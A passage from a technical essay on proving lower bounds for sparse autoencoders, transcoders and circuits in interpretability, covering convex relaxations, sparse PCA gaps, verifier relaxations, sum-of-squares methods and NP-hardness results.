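where $(\cdot)_+$ is the ReLU and the second term is *weight decay*, a penalty on squared weights.

As with dictionary columns and their strengths, rescaling lets us fix the length of $u_j$ at 1 and replace weight decay with the penalty $\beta|\alpha_j|$. The problem now looks like finding a sparse code for $y$ in a fixed dictionary, with one column $(Xu)_+$ for every possible direction $u$. Its certificate has the same form as before. If a vector $v$ satisfies

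$$|v^\top(Xu)_+|\le\beta\quad\text{for every } u \text{ of length } 1,$$

then no network of any width has an objective value below $\tfrac12\|y\|^2-\tfrac12\|y-v\|^2$.

For example, suppose the inputs are 1 and −1, both targets are 1, and $\beta=0.2$. If all neurons start with positive input weights, none fires on the input −1, and gradient descent never changes that. Training ends at an objective value of 0.68. The only two directions are $u=1$ and $u=-1$, with columns $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so $v=(0.2,0.2)$ is allowed. This gives a lower bound of $1-0.64=0.36$, so the trained network is at most 0.32 above the optimum. A network with one neuron for each direction reaches 0.36.

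### Too many activation patterns

With more than one dimension there are infinitely many directions to check, but only finitely many ways for a neuron to switch on and off across the recorded inputs. For all directions that share an on-off pattern $D_i$, the ReLU is linear, so $(Xu)_+=D_iXu$. Pilanci and Ergen give each pattern its own pair of weight vectors, one for neurons with positive output weights and one for negative. The result is a convex problem:

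$$\min_{a_i,b_i}\ \tfrac12\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P}D_iX(a_i-b_i)-y\Big\|_2^2+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{P}\big(\|a_i\|_2+\|b_i\|_2\big),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ must produce pattern $i$. An optimal solution needs at most $n+1$ neurons. For narrower networks, the optimum of the convex problem is still a lower bound.

In a plane, $n$ inputs allow at most $2n$ patterns. For inputs that span $r$ dimensions, the limit is

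$$P\ \le\ 2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k},$$

and inputs in general position reach it. A million tokens in 768 dimensions would have more than $10^{2700}$ patterns. For fixed $r$ the cost is polynomial in $n$, which is practical for an image filter that reads nine pixels. The exponential dependence on $r$ is unavoidable unless P = NP.

*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) points out that there are far fewer patterns if the weights are sparse, but a transcoder's encoder directions normally are not sparse. *Training Under Challenge* (2026) uses the same enumeration to find the exact minimum error of a single ReLU layer. This version has no weight penalty, but it also has no decoder, and it still requires enumerating every pattern.

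A transcoder has hundreds or thousands of outputs, which makes the problem even harder. *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs* (Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the exact convex form involves completely positive matrices, the kind that also appeared for dictionaries. Replacing them with matrices that pass simpler tests gives a lower bound, but the relaxed problem still involves the patterns. *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever, 2025) derives a completely positive problem for infinitely wide networks. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) derives one for quantised networks of any depth, and notes that exact training remains intractable because the difficulty now lies in deciding which matrices are completely positive.

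A looser bound takes little computation because it doesn't require going through the patterns. The vector $(Xu)_+$ is never longer than $Xu$, whose length is at most the largest singular value of $X$. Any $v$ no longer than $\beta$ divided by that singular value is therefore allowed. In the example with two inputs, this gives $v=(0.1,0.1)$ and a bound of 0.19 instead of 0.36.

### Sampling patterns gives a bound in the wrong direction

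The usual way to handle the large number of patterns is to sample some of them at random, as *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) does to make its convex problem tractable. This works well as a training method. Kim and Pilanci (2024) found in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* that about 30 neurons were enough to optimise the objective well in a test with 300 inputs in 10 dimensions, where the full problem has around $30^{10}$ variables.

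Sampling doesn't give a relaxation in the sense needed for a certificate, however, because leaving out patterns removes options and can only raise the minimum. Kim and Pilanci prove a limit on how much. If $p^*$ is the true optimum and $\tilde p$ the optimum with sampled patterns, then with high probability

$$p^*\ \le\ \tilde p\ \le\ C\sqrt{\log 2n}\;p^* .$$

Dividing $\tilde p$ by the factor on the right would give a lower bound on $p^*$. For a million inputs the square root is about 3.8, so even with $C=1$ the bound would be only about a quarter of $\tilde p$. In the theorem, $C$ is an unspecified constant of at least 1. The theorem also assumes a single output, $n$ proportional to the dimension, and inputs with independent Gaussian entries, unlike the activations of a language model. If, in addition, few enough patterns change during training, the same factor limits how far above the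 optimum gradient descent can end.

### At most one neuron per region

Del Grande, Brune and Carioni (2026), in *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks*, use duality to ask what the optimal networks look like. They allow infinitely many neurons, even a continuous spread of them, and penalise the total size of the output weights. Their dual certificate is the function

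$$\eta(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,(w^\top x_i)_+ ,$$

whose absolute value is at most 1 for every direction $w$ of length 1. An optimal network can have neurons only where it equals 1.

$\eta$ is linear on each region of directions that share an on-off pattern. A non-zero linear function on a sphere is largest at a single point, so each region contains at most one optimal neuron. Del Grande and colleagues treat the boundaries between regions in the same way. Every optimal network is therefore finite, with at most $3^n$ neurons, or on the order of $n^d$ when there are more inputs than dimensions. In the example with inputs 1 and −1, $\eta(w)=|w|$ equals 1 at both directions, and the optimal network has a neuron at each.

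They also show that the optimal network is unique if $|\eta|$ equals 1 only at the network's own neurons and the neurons' outputs on the data are linearly independent. Under a further condition on $\eta$, the number of neurons stays the same when the noise and penalty are small enough.

These are upper limits on how many neurons an optimal network uses, so they don't show that a transcoder with fewer features would fail. Even if the unique optimum had 500 neurons, a network with 400 could have an objective value only slightly higher.

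### Penalties on weights and penalties on activations

A more basic mismatch is that the convex results assume a penalty on weights, whereas a transcoder's sparsity comes from penalising or limiting activations. Suppose two neurons have weights of the same size and fire equally strongly, one on 10 tokens and the other on 10,000. Weight decay penalises them equally, but an L1 penalty on activations is a thousand times larger for the second neuron.

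A lower bound on the optimum under weight decay doesn't give us the lower bound we need under the activation penalty. A neuron's activation on an input is at most the length of $u$ times the length of the input, so small weights force small activations. The converse fails because a neuron with large weights may hardly ever fire. With suitable scaling, the optimum under weight decay is therefore at least as high as the optimum under the activation penalty, so a lower bound on the first may exceed the second.

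We can adapt the certificate instead of converting its result. With an L1 penalty $\lambda$ on activations and decoder columns of length 1, we give each token its own dual vector of length at most $\lambda$. No neuron's gain can then exceed its penalty, whichever tokens it fires on. This gives the one-feature-per-token bound from the dictionary problem, with the layer's output in place of the activation. The bound is valid for transcoders of any width, but it is as loose as the dictionary bound.

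Requiring a ReLU encoder to compute the codes usually doesn't improve the bound. As with SAEs, this is because most language models normalise all inputs to the MLP to the same length, up to a fixed rescaling of each coordinate. TopK transcoders have no activation penalty, and neither kind of bound applies to them.

### Bilinear layers and tensor rank

Some of these difficulties disappear if the MLP has no on-off switches. A *bilinear* layer multiplies two linear functions of the input entry by entry, $(Wx)\odot(Vx)$. Each output is a quadratic function $x^\top Q_kx$ with a symmetric matrix $Q_k$, and together these matrices form a *tensor*, a three-dimensional array of numbers. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) splits such layers into eigenvector features that reproduce the original computation exactly. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) finds, without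 using any inputs, low-rank structure in models trained on several tasks. It reports that bilinear layers perform only slightly worse than the layers common in competitive models.

For a single output, the eigenvectors $e_i$ of $Q$ give an optimal decomposition. We can use them to write $x^\top Qx$ as a weighted sum of squares $(e_i^\top x)^2$, and the smallest possible number of squares is the rank of $Q$. When many outputs share the same squares, the smallest number of squares is a kind of *tensor rank*, which is NP-hard to compute in general.

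*Flattening* the tensor means stacking the matrices $Q_k$ vertically into one tall matrix. Each square contributes a rank-one matrix to this stack, so the number of squares is at least the rank of the stack. The singular values of the stack also bound the error of any shorter sum from below, as they did for a single weight matrix.

The bound can be too low even in two dimensions. Suppose the outputs are $x_1^2-x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$. The stack has two columns, so its rank is 2, but two squares are not enough. If they were, each square would be a combination $s(x_1^2-x_2^2)+2t\,x_1x_2$ of the two outputs. The matrix of that combination has determinant $-(s^2+t^2)$, which is nonzero unless $s=t=0$, but the matrix of a square has determinant 0. Three squares are enough, since $2x_1x_2=(x_1+x_2)^2-x_1^2-x_2^2$. If a piece may be any product of two linear functions, two pieces are enough, because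 $x_1^2-x_2^2=(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$.

For a layer with 768 inputs, the stack has 768 columns, so this bound cannot exceed 768, however many squares the layer needs. Like the rank of a weight matrix, it concerns the total number of pieces, so it has the same limitation for per-input sparsity. Better bounds may be possible, since the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) lists interpretability among the least developed uses of tensor methods.

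*Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts*, by Bartan and Pilanci, proves a stronger result for fitting a new quadratic layer. For two-layer networks whose neurons apply a polynomial of degree two, the paper's semidefinite relaxation of the training problem is always tight and solvable in polynomial time. A transcoder built from such neurons could therefore have an exact certificate for its training objective, but the certificate would not show how few features the transcoder needs on each input.

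## How tight the relaxations have proved to be

A theorem guarantees that the relaxation is tight for Bartan and Pilanci's quadratic networks. Most relaxations have no such guarantee, so researchers measure the gap on examples. Nearly all of these measurements are on problems that only resemble interpretability decompositions, and the gaps range from zero to several times the true optimum.

The most direct way to measure a relaxation's tightness is to solve a small problem exactly and compare the true optimum with the relaxed one. On larger problems, researchers can generate data from a known, or *planted*, solution and compare the bound with that solution's objective value. This may make the relaxation look looser than it is, because the planted solution need not be optimal. In Wang and colleagues' counterexample, for instance, the true dictionary had a higher L1 than a rotated one. Neither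 comparison is needed when the relaxed solution satisfies the constraints that the relaxation dropped, because it then also solves the original problem and the gap is zero.

### Sparse PCA and matrices of rank one

*Sparse principal component analysis* (sparse PCA) looks for the direction of greatest variance that uses at most $k$ of a dataset's $p$ variables:

$$\max_x\ x^\top\Sigma x\quad\text{subject to } \|x\|_2=1,\ \|x\|_0\le k,$$

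where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. This is a fairly distant relative of dictionary learning. The direction itself is sparse, whereas an SAE has dense directions and sparse codes, and the basic problem asks for only one direction. Since it is a maximisation, a relaxation gives an upper bound.

Bertsimas, Cory-Wright and Pauphilet (2020), in *Solving Large-Scale Sparse PCA to Certifiable (Near) Optimality*, replace $xx^\top$ with a positive semidefinite matrix $X$ whose diagonal sums to 1. The relaxation doesn't require $X$ to have rank one, as it would if it came from a single direction $x$. It also lets the solution include a fraction $s_i$ of each variable, between 0 and 1, and requires these fractions to total at most $k$.

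Suppose two variables have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the direction may use only one of them. The true maximum is 1. The simplest relaxation requires $X_{ii}\le s_i$ and $|X_{ij}|\le s_i/2$ for $i\ne j$. It allows half of each variable, with ½ on the diagonal of $X$ and ¼ off it, for a value of 1.4. This matrix has rank two and corresponds to no single direction. Bertsimas and colleagues add two further constraints, one of which is

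$$\sum_j X_{ij}^2\le X_{ii}\,s_i .$$

The matrix violates the constraint, since $\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}$ exceeds $\tfrac14$. In this example, the constraint forces the off-diagonal entries to zero, and the bound falls to 1.

Because of the same constraint, a rank-one solution of the relaxation is also optimal for the original problem. If $X=xx^\top$, the left-hand side is $x_i^2$ times the squared length of $x$, which is 1. So $x_i^2\le x_i^2s_i$, and $s_i$ must equal 1 wherever $x_i$ is not zero. The fractions $s_i$ total at most $k$, so $x$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries and solves the original problem.

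On real datasets with known optima, the extra constraints made a very large difference:

| Dataset | Variables | Non-zero entries allowed | Gap, simple relaxation | Gap, extra constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitprops | 13 | 5 | 23.8% | 0.71% |
| Wine | 13 | 5 | 36.8% | 1.56% |
| Miniboone | 50 | 5 | 781% | 0.00% |
| Miniboone | 50 | 20 | 120% | 0.00% |

So a bound may be poor because the constraints were poorly chosen, not because the problem is hard. The better bound for Miniboone with five entries took 163 seconds to compute, while the weaker one took 7.

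For larger datasets, Bertsimas and colleagues had to weaken the semidefinite constraint to save memory. With 1,300 variables and 20 non-zero entries, the gap was 5.9% after four and a half hours. On datasets with 2,000 to 7,000 variables, gaps ranged from 0.01% to 54.4%, and size did not predict them well. With ten non-zero entries, one dataset had a gap of 54.4% on its first 4,000 variables and 2.2% on all 5,000. These figures compare the bound with the best solution found, so a large gap could come from a bad solution rather than a loose bound.

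The exact solver was more sensitive to the number of non-zero entries than to the number of variables. It found the best 5 of 1,300 variables in under three minutes, but with 101 variables and 20 non-zero entries, it still had a 12% gap after ten minutes.

### Several directions at once

An SAE learns many columns together, so sparse PCA with several directions is a closer comparison. Cory-Wright and Pauphilet (2022), in *Sparse PCA With Multiple Components*, look for two or three perpendicular sparse directions that together explain as much variance as possible. On the 13-variable Pitprops data, with a fixed number of non-zero entries for each direction, their better relaxation took under two seconds. Its bound on the share of variance explained was within 0.004 of the exact solver's bound in all but one case. When they fixed only the total number of non-zero entries, the bounds were looser,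 for example 0.570 against 0.539 for nine entries across three directions.

The exact solver already gave an invalid bound at this size. For three directions with 12 entries in total, its upper bound on the fraction of variance explained was 0.5440 after an hour, but Cory-Wright and Pauphilet had a solution that explained 0.5738. They attribute this to numerical instability and stopped relying on the solver's bounds for larger cases. Checking an independently verifiable certificate would have revealed the error even without the better solution.

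The paper's abstract mentions gaps of about 1% to 5% on datasets with hundreds or thousands of variables. But across seven datasets with 13 to 1,300 variables, the average gaps of its three methods were between 18% and 19%. In one case, the relaxation that takes the least compute gave an upper bound of 100.7% on the share of variance explained, which is useless because that share can't exceed 100%.

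Still, the work illustrates why bounds matter. An earlier study had compared six methods for finding six directions in the Pitprops data. The best explained about 70% of the variance with 46 non-zero entries, and the study concluded that no six highly sparse, nearly perpendicular and uncorrelated directions could explain most of the variance. Cory-Wright and Pauphilet found six directions that explain 81% with 24 entries. Their problem is slightly easier because they don't require the directions to be uncorrelated, but the six earlier methods had missed solutions with about half as many entries. Similar results from several SAE training methods could be misleading in the same way.

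A set of directions can be suboptimal even when each direction is certified optimal given the previous ones. *A Decomposition Framework for Certifiably Optimal Orthogonal Sparse PCA* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) gives a method that certifies directions in this way, and notes that the variance explained by later directions depends on the earlier ones. For example, suppose four variables have variance 1, neighbouring variables have correlations 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the other pairs are uncorrelated, and each direction may use two variables. The best first direction combines the middle two variables and explains 1.6. The best perpendicular direction then explains only 1, for a total of 2.6. Using one direction for the first two variables and another for the last two explains 1.5 each, for a total of 3.

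### Sparse regression and TopK codes

Sparse regression is much closer to SAEs. It predicts a list of numbers from at most $k$ of many predictors. If the list is an activation $x$ and the predictors are the columns of a fixed dictionary, this means finding the best code with $k$ active features, except that an SAE also requires the strengths to be non-negative. A certified solution would show how much a TopK encoder loses on that input, which the L1 certificates for fixed dictionaries can't do.

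Solvers for this problem use *branch and bound*. They split the possible solutions into those that use a given predictor and those that don't, compute a lower bound for each group, and discard any group whose bound is worse than the best solution found so far. *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (2026) speeds up this search by processing many groups in parallel. It describes an earlier method that handles roughly 10,000 to 100,000 predictors. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (Liu, Lodi and Shafiee, 2026) computes the lower bounds orders of magnitude faster than before. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) closes the optimality gap on every problem it reports.

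A dictionary with 131,072 columns is only slightly larger than the largest of these problems, but the earlier method needs enough data points and a large enough *ridge penalty* to solve problems of that size, and the dictionary problem has neither. The ridge penalty is a multiple $\mu$ of the sum of squared strengths. The standard relaxation lets the solution include a fraction $s_j$ of predictor $j$ and changes that predictor's ridge penalty from $\mu z_j^2$ to $\mu z_j^2/s_j$. Using half a predictor therefore doubles its ridge penalty, which discourages fractions.

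SAE objectives normally have no ridge penalty. Without one, and with no cap on feature strengths, the relaxation can use a tiny fraction of every feature with almost no sparsity penalty, so the bound falls to the error achievable with all features, which is usually zero. In a regression with more data points than predictors, a solver can use part of the squared error in place of the ridge penalty. That doesn't work for a dictionary with more columns than dimensions, because some combinations of its columns cancel exactly and leave the error unchanged. The regression results are therefore encouraging about the software, but they don't show that the bounds would be tight for SAE codes.

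### Relaxing neurons one at a time

Certificates for circuits depend on neural network verifiers, so the looseness of a verifier's relaxation matters for them. However, researchers have measured that looseness on robustness questions rather than on circuits.

The usual relaxation replaces each ReLU with a triangle. If a neuron's input $a$ lies between $-2$ and $2$, its output $y$ only has to satisfy $y\ge0$, $y\ge a$ and $y\le(a+2)/2$. For one neuron by itself, no convex relaxation is tighter. But suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between $-1$ and $1$, and a network adds the outputs of two neurons:

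$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

The true maximum is 2. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, the triangles allow each neuron to output 1.5, so the relaxation gives 3. It doesn't account for the two neurons being unable to both be far above their true values.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that a large family of verifiers shared this limit. They also proved that taking the dual of the original non-convex problem gives no better bound than the best relaxation of this kind. To see whether the limit mattered in practice, they solved that best relaxation exactly, which took more than 22 CPU-years. For networks that had not been trained to be easy to verify, the largest perturbation it could prove harmless on ten images of handwritten digits was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest harmful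 perturbation an attack found.

Training a network using a verifier made the relaxation much tighter. For one ordinary network, an exact solver with a one-hour limit showed that small perturbations could fool the network on between 10.2% and 13.5% of test images, while the relaxation could only prove that the share was at most 26.4%. For a verifier-trained network with the same architecture, tested with larger perturbations, the exact figure was 14.5% and the relaxation's upper bound was 17.2%. Perhaps researchers could also train decompositions to have small certified gaps, though this might make them worse in other ways.

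Several methods have since passed the 2019 limit. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) explains one that relaxes small groups of neurons together. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) still relaxes neurons separately, but relates each output to the previous layer's values instead of only to the neuron's total input. In the example, the first output is at most $1+x_2$ and the second at most $1-x_2$, so their sum is at most 2, which is exact. There are exponentially many such constraints, but a program can quickly find the most violated one, so it can add only those that matter.

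No relaxation of this general kind is exact for every network. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that even the best convex relaxation of each whole layer can have an arbitrarily large error. In one of its examples, the first layer can output $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ but not their midpoint, $(1,1)$. The rest of the network computes $|u_1-1|+|u_2-1|$, which is at least 1 on every output the first layer can produce. A convex relaxation has to include the midpoint, where the value is 0. Splitting the inputs into enough regions, or adding suitable neurons that leave the network's function unchanged, makes the bound exact.

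### Exact in 95 of 100 small networks

A more recent method uses the same kind of matrix as the semidefinite relaxation of dictionary learning. Verifying a ReLU network is exactly equivalent to solving a linear problem over completely positive matrices. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this problem to *doubly non-negative* matrices, which are positive semidefinite and have no negative entries.

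They tested it on 100 networks with random weights, two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, and compared its bounds with those of an exact solver. It found the true optimum in 95% of cases, and a separate procedure certified the optimum in each of them. For other small architectures, the share was between 84% and 100%. The relaxation itself was exact in all but two instances. Most failures came from a shortcut that Zhang and colleagues use to save memory.

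The shortcut writes the large matrix as $YY^\top$, where $Y$ has only two columns. This makes the problem non-convex again, so the solver may stop at a local optimum. For a minimisation, the value at a local optimum can be too high to be a valid lower bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for dual multipliers that prove the solution globally optimal for the relaxation. Their procedure never certified a suboptimal solution, but it currently requires solving a semidefinite programme as large as the one they wanted to avoid. Solving the relaxation directly ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. They leave open whether the relaxation stays exact for larger, trained networks.

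I wouldn't infer much about SAEs from the 95% figure. For the plain SAE objective, the doubly non-negative relaxation is exact when the number of features is unlimited, but the bound is still weak because it leaves out the limit on that number.

### Sums of squares and planted dictionaries

*Sum-of-squares* methods can keep the width limit. They prove a lower bound on a polynomial by writing the polynomial minus the bound as a sum of squares. For example, $x^2-2x+3=(x-1)^2+2$, so the polynomial is never below 2. A semidefinite programme can search for the best bound of this form, and allowing squares of higher-degree polynomials gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. The SAE objective is a polynomial in the entries of the dictionary and the codes, because the L1 norm of a non-negative code is the sum of its entries. The method therefore applies to a dictionary of any fixed width.

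The best-known result on dictionaries is about recovering them. Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2015), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, assume that the data come from a planted dictionary with $m$ columns, at most a constant factor more than the number of dimensions, and that at most a share $\tau$ of the features is active at once. Their algorithm recovers every column to any fixed accuracy in time

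$$m^{O(\log m/\log(1/\tau))},$$

which is polynomial if $\tau$ shrinks like a power of $m$. Previous algorithms with comparable assumptions needed much sparser codes.

The theorem's assumptions fit SAEs poorly. It assumes that two features are rarely strong together, which excludes a labrador feature that fires only when the dog feature does. It also assumes that positive and negative strengths cancel on average, but SAE strengths are never negative. Finally, the theorem gives no lower bound on the loss of a particular trained dictionary.

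### Has anyone certified an SAE?

Nobody appears to have published a lower bound computed for an SAE on real language-model activations, apart from bounds that follow trivially from formulas such as the one-feature-per-token bound. Two papers from 2026 use SAEs to certify other properties of language models. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and derive an upper bound on the original model's expected loss. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses the sparsity of an SAE to bound how well a language model generalises to new text. Both guarantees could hold for an SAE even if another dictionary were ten times sparser.

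The closest comparison for dictionaries uses artificial data. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 features on points arranged in a cross in the plane. The theory predicts that an optimal dictionary needs one feature for each of the four arms, and exactly four of the 30 became active. For data along a single line, Dorrell derived the optimal dictionary exactly, and trained dictionaries again matched it. However, both cases had more than enough features, while the difficult case for SAEs is when features are scarce and tokens have to share them.

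Circuits are further along, since some of the circuits for handwritten digits met their lower bounds, subject to the assumption of monotonicity.

### An experiment with forty activations

A small experiment could measure the relaxation gap when there are few features. It would place three features in a plane, at angles of 0, 110 and 230 degrees, and generate 40 activations, each a non-negative combination of one or two features plus a little noise. The dictionary would have three columns of length 1, so three angles would specify it completely.

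This is small enough to find the global optimum with proof, by extending the certificate for a fixed dictionary to a small neighbourhood around it. Suppose $\theta$ is an allowed dual vector for one activation, so its inner product with every column is at most $\lambda$. If each column moves by a distance of at most $\delta$, those inner products rise by at most $\delta\|\theta\|_2$. The vector

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\delta\|\theta\|_2}\,\theta$$

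is therefore allowed for every dictionary in the neighbourhood. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the optimal loss for the fixed dictionary was 0.7, this proves that turning each column by up to one degree cannot bring the loss below 0.688.

Dividing the circle into two-degree intervals gives just under a million combinations of three columns, ignoring order. A computer can bound the average loss for each combination, discard those whose bound exceeds the best loss found so far, and divide the rest into smaller intervals. Repeating this gives the optimum to any chosen accuracy, along with a list of dual vectors that anyone can check.

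The relaxations can then run on the same data. The one-feature-per-token formula is trivial to compute. A sum-of-squares bound that keeps the limit of three columns is also manageable, because no term multiplies the codes of different tokens. Each token involves nine unknowns, six for the dictionary and three for its code, so squares of quadratic polynomials give one 55-by-55 matrix per token.

Finally, one could train a few hundred SAEs from random starting points and record each one's loss twice, once with the encoder's codes and once with the best codes for its dictionary. The difference between these two losses is due to the encoder, the difference between the second loss and the true optimum is due to the dictionary, and the difference between the true optimum and each relaxed bound is due to the relaxation. Computing the planted dictionary's loss as well would show whether the dictionary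 that generated the data is also the best one for the objective.

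## Why proofs of minimality become infeasible at scale

The forty-activation experiment is feasible because three angles specify its whole dictionary. The dictionary of an SAE with 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions contains 537 million numbers. Size alone would be a serious problem, but there are three others that faster hardware wouldn't solve. Probably no fast method works on every dataset, some true bounds may have no short proof, and even on typical data a good bound can be harder to find than a good solution.

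### Hard cases for dictionaries

A method is fast here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size (*polynomial time*). *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve, and *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check fast. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Such a method would mean that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is *NP-complete*.

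Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proves that it is NP-hard to find the dictionary whose exact codes have the fewest non-zero entries (the lowest L0). This holds even if the dictionary has only as many columns as dimensions and the activations contain only zeros and ones. A dictionary of this size is an invertible matrix, so the task is to choose the invertible matrix that gives the sparsest codes. For the inputs $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(1,-1)$, codes along the axis directions have six non-zero entries in total, while codes along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have three.

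Approximation is hard too. With $m$ dimensions, no fast method always comes within a factor of

$$2^{(\log m)^{1-\epsilon}}$$

of the best sparsity, for any fixed $\epsilon>0$, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial. This factor eventually exceeds any power of $\log m$, but the theorem gives no number for 4,096 dimensions. It also limits lower bounds, because a bound that was always within this factor of the optimum would itself be such an approximation.

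*Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (2015) covers codes that reconstruct the data approximately with a fixed number of active features, which is close to the TopK objective. The problem is NP-hard even with two dictionary columns and one active feature per input. In that case, the task is to fit two lines through the origin to a cloud of points, which is easy in two dimensions but becomes hard as the number of dimensions grows. Unless P = NP, no method can get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time polynomial in the size of the data and $1/\varepsilon$.

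The convex version of dictionary learning, which has no limit on width, involves completely positive matrices. *On the Computational Complexity of Membership Problems for the Completely Positive Cone* (Dickinson and Gijben, 2011) proves that recognising these matrices is NP-hard, even if either answer is accepted for matrices very near the cone's boundary. This matters for objectives whose unlimited-width optimum has no simple formula, such as the mixture of L1 and L2, but not for the plain SAE objective, which has one.

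### Which circuit questions are hard

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies many questions about circuits of neurons in multilayer networks. In most of these questions, a circuit is faithful if deleting all the other neurons leaves the network's output unchanged.

| Question | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
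| Is there a faithful circuit with at most $u$ neurons? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Is there a subset-minimal circuit with at most $u$ neurons? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find any subset-minimal circuit | open | open |
| Find any quasi-minimal circuit | polynomial time | open |
| Is there a blocking set with at most $u$ neurons? | NP-hard | NP-hard |

$\Sigma_2^p$ is a class of problems believed to be harder than NP. Here the extra difficulty comes from choosing a circuit and then checking it on every possible input.

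Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find, but most of their neurons may be unnecessary, so they give no useful lower bound. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular search, which deletes components one at a time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. The search runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problems in the table.

Unless standard conjectures are false, no fast method always finds a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within whatever percentage the researcher chooses. Several kinds of randomised method fail as well. These results don't rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit at most twice the smallest size, for example.

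The proof uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a group of people includes $k$ who all know each other. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with an input neuron, a neuron for each person, and a neuron for each pair who know each other. A pair's neuron fires only if both people's neurons do, and the output neuron fires only if at least $k(k-1)/2$ pairs do. For $k=3$, a faithful circuit with eight neurons must consist of the input, the output, three pairs and three people. Three people who form three such pairs all know each other, so finding the circuit solves the problem.

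That network has only four layers, so shallow networks aren't necessarily easier. Its connection weights are also all non-negative, so adding a neuron never lowers the output, and faithfulness is therefore monotone. Monotonicity makes the hitting-set bound valid, but finding the smallest circuit remains NP-hard.

### When "none exists" has no short proof

Running a 12-component circuit on an input can show that 12 components are enough for that input, but there is no similarly obvious way to prove that 11 are too few.

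Most complexity theorists believe that NP differs from *coNP*, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check fast. If they are right, some networks have a smallest circuit with no short proof of minimality in any proof system. The circuit problem is NP-complete, so every problem in NP translates into it. If every true claim of minimality had a short proof, every "no" answer to every problem in NP would have one too, and NP would equal coNP. Unlimited computing power for finding a proof wouldn't help, because the proof would still be too long to write down or check.

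The argument doesn't identify these networks, and many individual networks, perhaps including the handwritten-digit classifier, may have short proofs.

If a claim covers all possible inputs, even one deletion can be hard to justify. Simas proves that deciding whether one input to a system can be removed is coNP-complete. The proof takes a logical formula and adds a switch as an input. When the switch is off, the system always accepts. When it is on, accepting is the only best action if the formula is true, but accepting and rejecting tie if the formula is false. Deleting the switch is therefore safe only if the formula is true for every setting of its variables, so a proof of safety has to rule out every counterexample, while a single counterexample is enough to show that the deletion is unsafe.

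The same construction works for an internal component. Suppose one neuron fires exactly when the formula is false, and its output is added to the network's. Removing that neuron is then harmless on every input only if the formula is always true.

Exact dual certificates for dictionaries can have this problem too. The dual of a problem over completely positive matrices uses *copositive* matrices, which are symmetric matrices $M$ with $y^\top My\ge0$ for every non-negative $y$. In the earlier example of five tokens in a ring, we can prove that no non-negative codes produce the given similarities using the copositive matrix with 1 on the diagonal, −1 for neighbours and 1 elsewhere. Multiplying each entry by the corresponding similarity and summing gives $8.5-10=-1.5$, whereas any completely positive matrix would give at least zero.

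Checking whether a matrix is copositive is manageable for five tokens but coNP-complete in general. *Demystifying the characterization of SDP matrices in mathematical programming* (2022) explains why some copositive matrices probably have no short proof of copositivity. Semidefinite relaxations avoid this difficulty by using only copositive matrices that are easy to recognise, but this can loosen the bounds.

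Even a solution may be too long to write down when arithmetic is exact and width is limited. Majumdar (2026), in *Constrained Nonnegative Gram Feasibility is ∃ℝ-Complete*, studies whether non-negative codes with two features can produce a partly specified similarity matrix that satisfies some linear equations. If two tokens have codes $(x,1)$ and $(y,1)$, their similarity is $xy+1$, so the equations can force one number to be the product of two others. A few dozen equations can therefore encode squaring 2 forty times, which gives a number with about a trillion binary digits. Majumdar proves that the problem is complete for ∃ℝ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger, but the complexity of the version without the extra equations remains open. An SAE with some tolerance for error should be less affected, because small rounding errors change its loss only slightly.

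### Random data can be easy to optimise and hard to certify

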